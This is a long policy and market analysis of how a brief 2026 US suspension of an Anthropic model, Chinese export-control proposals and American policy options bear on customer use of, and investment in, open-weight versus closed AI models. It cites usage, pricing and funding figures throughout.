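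Zhipu's later share price is harder to interpret. The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu MiniMax face pressure* reports that the company reached a market value of HK$1 trillion later in June, then fell more than 20% within days, around the time the controls ended. Investors may have been betting on a long shutdown, or they may have been reacting to the approaching date on which early investors could sell. On that date the shares rose 13%, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026), because most of the early investors had promised to keep their shares. A week after Fable 5 returned, Zhipu was still worth almost 50% more than on the day of the order. If the order had caused most of the gain, and investors believed the danger had passed, the gain should have disappeared.

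A higher share price lets a company raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares, although trading in existing shares brings it no new investment. In July Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale. Raising that much would have taken about 29 million shares at the June 12 price, but fewer than 20 million at the July 7 price.

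Zhipu, an open-weight developer, raised this money within five weeks of the order, but it is uncertain how much of it was due to the order. The company had announced plans in early June, before the order, to raise 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) through a second listing in mainland China. Lee attributes such plans to the cost of training models, which Zhipu could not cover from its own earnings. It lost 3.18 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million.

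### Usage before and after the order

OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account, publishes how much text each model processes. In the week of September 7 to 13, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens and American ones 21.8 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models led for the 20th week in a row.

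Counting back 20 weeks puts the start of that run in the week of April 27, more than six weeks before the order. Chinese models had also led for three weeks in March, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, and American ones overtook them only briefly in April. The order cannot have started the shift towards Chinese models on OpenRouter, though it might have sped that shift up.

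Finding out would require weekly figures by country for June and July, but the available figures have a gap in that period.

| Week | All models, trillion tokens | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 13–19 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| One week before June 15 | 44.6 | – | – |
| Ending June 15 | 47.1 | – | – |
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |

The April figures come from Coinlive and the June ones from Digital Today. The columns for the two countries do not add up to the total, apparently because they include only the most popular models.

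Total usage on OpenRouter rose 5.6% in the week that ended three days after the order. It had grown by an average of about 11% a week since April, and it grew by about 8% a week from then until September. Usage therefore didn't surge at the time of the shutdown or accelerate afterward. This is weak evidence about whether customers moved to open models, because OpenRouter carries both open and closed models, and switching between them leaves the total unchanged.

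Even complete weekly data might not reveal an effect of 5% or 10% in June, because usage has changed by much more than that in other weeks. In the April week, when there was no shutdown, usage of Chinese models fell by 24% and usage of American ones rose by 21%. In the September week, usage of American models rose by 32% as Anthropic and OpenAI released new models.

The shutdown also removed very little usage. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for most businesses to build anything on it. The Claude models in OpenRouter's top ten that month were all older, and none of them went offline. A programmer who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could return to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

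The June delays do not seem to have driven customers away from GPT-5.6 for good. Customers had to wait 13 days for it, but by September its cheapest version, Luna, was the most used model on the platform, with 18.2 trillion tokens a week.

OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers who like to compare models and prices, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would. The data also leave out open-weight models that people download and run privately, so a company that reacted to the order by moving its work onto its own computers would disappear from the statistics.

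### What customers said and did

Fortune (2026) predicted that the order might give open models a big boost, since neither a developer nor a government can withdraw a model that customers run themselves. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.2 on the same grounds, saying that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene.

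There is little evidence of what customers did. The Information and PYMNTS reported growing interest in open models, but interest doesn't show that customers switched. Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, told Yicai that some of the world's leading technology companies had begun to consider Chinese open-source models, and that the trend sped up markedly from May to June. Most of that period came before the order, and Xiong attributed the trend to value for money.

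There is no well-known case of a large customer signing a contract with an open-weight developer, or moving its products to an open model, because of the shutdown. Some may have done so, since companies rarely announce why they change suppliers, and a large migration can take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. The best-documented customer reaction is that of Legion LegalTech, which went to court to get Fable 5 back.

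The order gave European buyers who worried about depending on American technology a concrete example of the risk. Mistral could cite it when selling to them, but that worry was already part of Mistral's appeal in 2025, when the risk was still hypothetical.

### Revocable access

The argument that the order will push customers to open models depends on the risk of future shutdowns. Suppose a company would lose $100,000 for every day without its AI model. An 18-day shutdown like this one would cost it $1.8 million. If the company expects one such shutdown every ten years, it should be willing to spend up to $180,000 a year on protection against them.

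Using an open-weight model is only one way to protect against losing access to a model, and often not the cheapest. Spencer Fane advises companies to cover sudden government action in their contracts and to require suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. The replacement can be a closed model. In June the obvious substitutes were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which stayed online and needed no new hardware.

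Open models also could not replace the abilities customers had lost with Fable 5. Early user tests, which The Next Web cautions were preliminary, put GLM-5.2 close to Claude Opus 4.7 on programming tasks. Opus 4.7 was still on sale and was already two steps behind Fable 5. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 that week could still pay less or protect themselves against a wider shutdown.

The stronger reason to switch to open models is to guard against a wider shutdown. A second closed supplier is good protection if the government has a quarrel with one company, but less useful if it restricts all the best American models at once. Some people suspected a quarrel with Anthropic, because the Department of War had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. But for the last few days of June, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were closed to the public, so a customer with contracts at Anthropic and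 OpenAI could use neither company's newest model.

An open-weight model also fully protects customers only if they run it themselves or can change hosts quickly. Zhipu first offered GLM-5.2 through a subscription. A business that depends on that subscription relies on a company in Beijing and on two governments, either of which could cut it off.

### A sudden order and a predictable law

Much of the disruption came from the lack of warning. If Commerce had given Anthropic three months' notice, the company could have built a system to verify its users' status, and Americans would have kept their access. Anthropic could also have contested the evidence before the shutdown. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a statutory process based on technical facts.

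The government gave no standard for when it would withdraw a model, which mattered as much as the lack of notice. No developer can yet make a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass, and Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not go that far, since it accepted a filter against one technique. But according to Spencer Fane, the government's letter of June 30 reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and set out no criteria, hearing or appeal.

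Predictable rules would not necessarily keep customers loyal. A law that permanently barred foreigners from the best American models would be clear, but it would push far more of them towards Chinese or European models than the unexpected 18-day outage did. They would have no reason to wait for access to return, and businesses could plan their switch.

A fixed review before release is much less likely to have that effect, because customers keep the models they already use. If every new closed model had to wait a month, closed models' lead over open ones would shrink by a month, but it would not shrink further with each release. The GPT-5.6 preview was close to such a review in practice, and its delay was under two weeks.

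The process in the executive order is more predictable than a surprise restriction but less predictable than a law. It limits the government's early access to 30 days, which developers can plan around. But the test for which models it covers is classified, so customers cannot predict whether the next model will be late. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish an export control with technical thresholds. Developers would then know which abilities bring a model under the rules, and could build the nationality checks before they needed them.

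## Where customers and investors put their money in 2025 and 2026

The June order lasted only 18 days, but customers moved work to open-weight models throughout 2026. By November, these models processed most of the text on two platforms that publish usage figures. Customers on both platforms still spent most of their money on closed models, and developers of closed models raised far more capital than developers of open-weight models.

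### Most of the text, a quarter of the money

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a year of traffic on the platform. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of December 1, 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. The table combines June figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and August figures reported in Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

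| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price ÷ average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

By mid-October the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

The last column comes from dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens, which gives its price relative to the platform's average. In August closed models had 86% of spending and 44% of tokens:

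Closed: 86 ÷ 44 = 1.95

Open: 14 ÷ 56 = 0.25

Ratio: 1.95 ÷ 0.25 = 7.8

Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reached the same result. For OpenRouter, taking "nearly three-quarters" as 74%, the calculation is:

Closed: 74 ÷ 22 = 3.36

Open: 26 ÷ 78 = 0.33

Ratio: 3.36 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10

This ratio is less certain because the token share comes from one week and the spending share may cover a longer period. With the 73% token share from two weeks earlier, the ratio would be just under 8.

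OpenRouter's average price at the end of November was $0.14 per million paid tokens, according to *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr. A million tokens therefore cost about $0.47 on a closed model and $0.05 on an open one.

Customers who pay a tenth of the price for an open model get a less capable product. DeepSeek, whose cheap Flash models are very popular, had 65% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in November, or about half of all tokens there. Its V4.1 Flash cost about $0.02 per million tokens, compared with $0.59 for Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Prices are closer among the strongest models. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, an older closed model from OpenAI.

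Closed models also kept growing. Their weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose 15-fold over the year, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, while the platform's total rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion. Paid spending on the platform rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had taken every dollar in January, their revenue there would have grown about sixfold.

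The most valuable business that open developers have taken is in programming. In January Anthropic received 76% of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming, according to ifanr. By November its share had fallen to 39%, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier.

### Whom the platforms leave out

Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and OpenRouter's can also switch easily. The two platforms' figures leave out private use of open-weight models, which makes open models look less popular than they are. The figures also underrepresent closed models, because they exclude people who chat with ChatGPT or pay for a Claude subscription, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

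The direct market is much larger than OpenRouter's. *State of AI*, a paper from OpenRouter investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put the platform's traffic in late 2025 at just over 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's service for programmers averaged 8.6 trillion a day that October. OpenRouter has grown enormously since, but its customers still spend little by industry standards. At $0.14 per million tokens, 250 trillion tokens a week would cost $35 million, or about $1.8 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in June.

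Only about one in eight of Vercel's large business customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of the open-weight share.

Vercel also measures open-weight use narrowly. It counts only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, and only when those companies serve the models themselves. This excludes Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and any Chinese model that an American host runs. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so it ignores discounts, and it sometimes revises its figures for earlier months. Its July report put the open-weight share of tokens in April at 11%, whereas Kitson gives 13%.

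### Capital for training and for hosting

The gap between open and closed developers is much wider in investor funding than in customer spending. The table lists large funding rounds from 2025 and 2026 but leaves out many smaller ones.

| Developer | Country | Weights of its main models | Capital raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | closed | $30 billion in February 2026, $65 billion in May, $117.6 billion in November |
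| OpenAI | United States | mostly closed | $40 billion in 2025, $122 billion in commitments in March 2026 |
| Reflection AI | United States | open | $2 billion in October 2025 |
| Mistral | France | some open, some closed | €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025 |
| Zhipu | China | mostly open | about $0.6 billion in January 2026, $4 billion in July |
| MiniMax | China | mostly open | about $0.6 billion in January 2026 |
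| Moonshot | China | open | about $0.5 billion in late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | China | open | relied on its founder's hedge fund through 2025 |

In November Anthropic completed its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The company received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private share sale, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a higher total because it includes nearly $2 billion that went to existing shareholders.

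The rounds listed for the six other developers below OpenAI add up to about $10 billion. Even if smaller rounds tripled that total, Anthropic's November sales alone would be about four times as large.

Investors may care more about revenue than about whether a developer publishes its weights. Reflection raised $2 billion before it had released a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory with no product and no published weights, reportedly raised the same amount in April 2025. Openness does not seem to have much reduced the amount Reflection could raise at that stage. Anthropic could raise far more because it already had large, fast-growing sales.

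Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, writes that many global investors avoid Chinese start-ups because of Beijing's technology regulation and pressure from American regulators. Moonshot's investors, for example, are mostly based in China. Since January 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that train large AI models, whether or not they publish the weights. Some regulation therefore probably moves money away from developers of open models, because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

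Sales do not yet cover the Chinese developers' costs. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted loss of $250 million. Zhipu's total loss was 4.7 billion yuan, more than six times its revenue, and its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan. Investors were willing to fund both companies even before the June order. By April Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their initial price.

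Investors can also profit from open-weight models without paying to train any. Together AI raised $305 million in February 2025 and Fireworks raised $250 million that October, both largely to run models for customers. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Fifty of them offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the highest price is 17 times the lowest. They compete partly on speed and reliability, so some can charge much more than others. Investment in hosting could keep growing even if nobody funded new open models.

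The funding table also leaves out companies that pay for open models out of their own profits, including Alibaba, Nvidia and, until recently, Meta. Their budgets for open models are hard to separate from other spending. Alibaba, for example, spent 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) on capital investment in 2025, but its data centres serve its whole cloud business.

### Why companies pay for open models

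Nvidia earns money from chips whether its customers run open or closed models. A free model can lead a hospital or bank to buy its own servers, which usually contain Nvidia chips. If, for example, Nvidia kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, an open model that cost $1 billion would pay for itself by bringing in $2 billion of chip orders. Open models also create customers other than Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and has invested in Reflection and Mistral, but also in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains whether customers choose open or closed models.

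Cloud companies have a similar motive. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models, but a business may rent Alibaba's computers to run them. For a young company, releasing free weights is also an inexpensive way to advertise abroad. MiniMax earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China. The American company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although it did not mention this at launch.

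State policy can add to these commercial reasons. In 2025 Zhipu raised money from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. According to Gordon, efficient open models are central to China's plan for an economy built around AI services. That support may not last, since China could still limit open releases.

Open weights are a sideline for OpenAI and put little of its income at risk. It released GPT-OSS in August 2025 to complement its paid service. The smaller version can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which suits customers that cannot send data to an outside company. The release also gave programmers an American alternative to DeepSeek.

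Meta released Llama openly partly to recruit researchers and weaken rivals, but it later began keeping its best models closed. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Llama once had a third of open-weight usage on OpenRouter and now has less than 0.1%.

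Competition is a more likely reason for Meta's change than regulation. No American law required the change, and California did not enact SB 53 until two months after Zuckerberg's statement. Meta was spending much more on AI by then, and each open release helped competitors catch up. Alibaba and Zhipu have also released some of their newest models as closed models, at least at first. Gordon suggests that pressure to make money may be the reason.

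### Price, quality, self-hosting or regulation

Open models were already cheaper than closed ones before customers switched to them in large numbers. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the median closed model costs 5.6 times as much as the median open one, and that the gap has not measurably changed since 2023. If that is right, price alone cannot explain why the switch came in 2026.

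Price began to matter more because of agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. At the average prices above, a task with 100 agent requests would cost about $4 on closed models and 40 cents on open ones, while the saving on a short chat would be about a cent.

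The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November, and the move to open-weight models was a major cause. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives OpenRouter's estimates of the causes. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, accounts for 33 percentage points of the fall, the move to open-weight models for 28, and a larger proportion of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, for 16. Cheaper new models account for only 3, so developers' price cuts were not the main reason.

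Better open models explain the timing well. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter by July, after it released V4 Flash at the end of April. No major AI law took effect in late April. In July open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel more than doubled, and over 90% of the increase came from Moonshot and Zhipu. Their newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so the customers who chose them wanted more than the lowest price.

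Demand for self-hosting cannot directly explain the growth on either platform, because neither counts private use. But concern about privacy has clearly grown. Accounts that require hosts not to keep their data made up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large businesses, lists data control among the reasons companies use open-weight models. Privacy laws such as the GDPR may contribute to demand for data control, but so may companies' ordinary wish to keep business information secret.

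These figures are most likely to show an effect of regulation in the month after the June order. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel rose from 61% in June to 65% in July, whereas a fall would be expected if the order had driven its customers to open models. The big closed developers' combined share fell from 95% to 89%, but Google accounted for most of the decline, and the order did not apply to Google.

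When Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, its daily volume on Vercel quickly went back almost exactly to its level before the shutdown. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, which could mean that early users had left or that few teams had tried it in its first days on sale. In August most teams used Fable 5 less, and more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much per token, so price probably mattered more than fear of another shutdown.

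The order could still have had a modest effect. GLM 5.2 became available to Vercel's customers on June 16, four days after the order, and some may have tried it because of the order and kept using it because it was good. Monthly totals cannot separate the effect of the order from that of the model's quality.

Vercel and OpenRouter could get closer to an answer by following individual customers and comparing teams that had used Fable 5 before the shutdown with similar teams that had used only Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Both groups could buy GLM 5.2 at the same price, so a better open model should attract them about equally. For example, if open models' share of tokens rose from 20% to 35% among the Fable 5 teams and from 20% to 32% among the others, the estimated effect of losing access would be the difference between the two increases, 3 percentage points, rather than the full 15. This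 comparison would still miss any effect on teams that had not lost a model but worried that they might.

The same method could test the effect of the EU's AI Act by comparing European and American customers before and after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. New models usually reach both groups at about the same time. The effect would be easiest to detect if a developer withheld a model from Europe or changed it only there. As with the GDPR, the comparison would understate the law's effect if developers made the same changes worldwide.

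The effect on investment is harder to test because a few very large deals dominate the totals. Anthropic raised $65 billion two weeks before the June order and $117.6 billion five months after it, so the order did not cut the company off from capital. Without the order, Anthropic might have raised more, or raised it on better terms. Investors' records from before each deal would be more useful than the totals, particularly if they showed a fund changing its offer because of a new rule.

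## Rules aimed at open-weight models in China and the United States

Customers and investors can move to open-weight models only as long as developers can legally publish them. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so a decision by the Chinese government could change the market for them more than laws in California or Europe have. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover its most advanced models, although the draft is lenient towards open releases. In the United States, officials and their critics have also been debating restrictions.

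### Why China has allowed open releases

According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, two shocks in late 2022 preceded China's turn to open-weight models. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Chinese laboratories rushed to build their own models, and open-weight models soon became central.

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services rather than model weights. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the state's content rules. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The regulation does not apply to developers that offer nothing to the Chinese public, so publishing weights does not in itself require approval. DeepSeek, Alibaba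 (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM) published models under these rules.

The Chinese government could have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk. Open releases also benefited Beijing by winning Chinese companies attention abroad, undercutting expensive American models and possibly bringing customers to Chinese cloud services. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because other companies can run the models for users on their own computers.

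President Xi Jinping endorsed open source at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), he urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". But Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to end open releases, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets seem a more likely reason.

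Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Mark Witzke, a researcher interviewed in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), expected that China might come to consider such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

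### The October 2026 export-control proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 14 bans and 26 restrictions to it (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these 40 entries, 23 are in AI.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the draft's main tests for large models, which include 10²⁶ operations of training compute (the same figure as in California's SB 53), at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency. The draft does not identify the rankings. If one of them measures use, the draft could cover a small, cheap model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only because many people use it.

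The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign customers. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreign customers | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an API, website or app | outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a customer's device | outside the controls |
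| Weights that are already public | outside the controls |
| New open-source release | automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad | ordinary export licence |

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold, but the controls don't cover its weights because they are already public. Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor of the same size. The ministry promises that companies with automatic licences will be able to export almost as soon as they apply.

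The draft would therefore make it easier to publish a model worldwide than to install a private copy at one foreign bank. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a security measure, since anyone, including a foreign military, can download a published model. Chinese developers could keep giving models away and selling online access, while the state oversaw private deals that transfer technology to particular foreign companies. Those deals are one of the few ways to earn money directly from weights, so the draft could reduce open developers' income without reducing the number of open models.

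The bans may matter more for open releases than the licences do. They would cover technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. A good general-purpose programming model may also be able to write malicious code. If officials decided that the ban covered such a model, an automatic licence would presumably not help.

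The public comment period closed on November 15. Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. Registration has not been slow so far. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. But researchers at major Chinese laboratories were still asking whether the rules cover models they train or run on foreign companies' servers.

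Fedasiuk (2026) predicts in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke, however, argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so.

Fedasiuk made the forecast two weeks before the proposal, so the automatic licence for open releases is some evidence against it. Thorbecke's account fits the draft better, but it describes the present, so both could turn out to be right. An automatic licence still requires an application, so officials would have a list of planned releases and could easily start refusing them. The forecast will face a stronger test when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that the government considers dangerous.

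This uncertainty affects investors differently from a ban. A fund that backs an open developer in Beijing has to judge whether the company will be allowed to publish its next model and, if not, whether it could make money by selling access. Zhipu and Alibaba have already kept some new models closed at first, so investors might keep funding a Chinese developer even after it stopped releasing open models, if it could make money by selling access.

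### American options

Existing American limits on Chinese models mostly concern government use. Turkel of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that New York State banned DeepSeek from government devices and that the Pentagon and Capitol Hill banned its chatbot. These bans don't prevent private companies from downloading DeepSeek's weights.

Broader measures are under discussion. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". Officials have also threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models, which MOFCOM condemned as a fabricated pretext. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed the July letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

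The US government has not previously restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models with public weights. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

The table lists the main options. The last column is a prediction based on which companies each rule would bind.

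| Option | Who would have to comply | Likely effect on customers and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | public agencies | small loss of users for Chinese developers |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American cloud companies | customers move to American open models or to closed ones |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Americans who do business with them | developers lose American revenue, but copies keep circulating |
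| Licence before an open release | American developers | fewer American open models, and Chinese ones gain |
| Checks on customers who rent AI chips | cloud companies | large open models become harder to use anonymously |

A US licensing requirement for open releases could easily defeat its own purpose. It would hold back OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's models, while DeepSeek kept publishing from China. To reduce the use of open models, the US government would also have to act against companies that host foreign ones. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* describes a similar tension in the June order, which restricted closed American models just as Zhipu and Moonshot released capable open ones.

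If China restricted open releases and the United States did not, money would probably go to American open developers, since customers would want a replacement for DeepSeek. If both countries restricted them, Mistral would gain, but many customers would return to closed models for lack of alternatives.

### What a ban could still reach

Nobody can recall public weights, because the copies work without the developer. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right "chokepoints", places where a few companies control something that many users need. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban could be implemented and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

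Hosting is the most obvious chokepoint, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a common form of compression, Kimi K3's weights take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them to hold the model. Most businesses would rather rent those chips from a cloud company, which the government can regulate. But a foreign intelligence service or a successful criminal gang could easily get 18 chips of its own. The smaller version of GPT-OSS runs on an ordinary computer, so the government can't control access to it by regulating cloud companies.

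A ban could also stop future releases from any developer the government controls. That would matter more each month. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best AI models grows about tenfold in a year:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A downloaded model would keep its current abilities and gain only what users could add by fine-tuning. Businesses that use it to summarise documents might be happy with it for years, but programmers would probably switch to a better model within months. Investors would react sooner than either group because they are funding the next model.

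### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Some Americans would rather increase the supply of domestic open models than restrict Chinese ones. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Competition law makes such cooperation risky. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the request on the condition that laboratories using the safe harbour publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations.

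The proposal is meant to make American open releases more reliable. The think tank also cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

Whether laboratories would accept the safe harbour depends mainly on how old a model is when they have to publish its weights. Suppose that a model's profits halve every six months and that competition between hosts takes all the remaining profit once the weights are public. The developer would lose half of the model's lifetime profit if it published after six months, a quarter after a year, and about 6% after two years. For a model that would otherwise earn $4 billion, publishing after a year would cost $1 billion. The safe harbour would have to be worth more than that, and a company that could protect itself against distillation on its own would turn it down.

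Laboratories might meet the condition more cheaply by building a small separate model to give away, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. Qiu and colleagues' formal model predicts this pattern when a law rewards openness. The proposal's value would therefore depend largely on how "capable" is defined. A definition tied to the best Chinese open model would keep up with the market, but it could also require a laboratory to release a model close to its best.

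The risk evaluation could give a laboratory a reason to want its model to fail. Companies normally have to pass a safety test before they can sell a product, but here the laboratory can sell access to its model either way, and must give the model away if it passes. A laboratory that found this expensive might emphasise the model's dangers, or put little effort into making it safe to publish. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by adding a condition to the safe harbour: if a laboratory's model fails the test, the laboratory must publish its best model that passed.

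Cooperation also carries risks, because laboratories that meet to discuss distillation could form a cartel by agreeing to publish as little as possible. A safe harbour limited to security would leave that agreement illegal but make it harder to detect. Published weights also make distillation easier, since the developer cannot cut off someone running a private copy, although there is less to learn from an open model that is a year old.

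The proposal would probably help companies that host open models or build products on them, because they could count on new models to replace the current ones. It might hurt independent open developers. Reflection AI would find it harder to raise billions for an open American model if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to publish free ones every year. The proposal could therefore increase the use of open models while reducing the number of companies that investors will fund to train them.

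### The security case and its critics

Supporters of limits worry most about hacking. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August and published the weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully took over a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

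Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its test results call for some caution. It ran the tests in isolated environments, so they do not show that anyone has misused the model. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capabilities of the open-weight models it evaluated, about four months behind the American frontier. If that estimate is right, withholding a dangerous closed model from the public delays access to similar capabilities by only a few months.

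Critics of limits reply that defenders need these tools too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive AI can spread widely. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, since a hospital can use an open model to find vulnerabilities in its own software. It is a weaker argument against a delay, because finding a vulnerability helps the hospital only if someone fixes it before an attacker exploits it. Limiting the model to trusted defenders for a few months would give them a head start.

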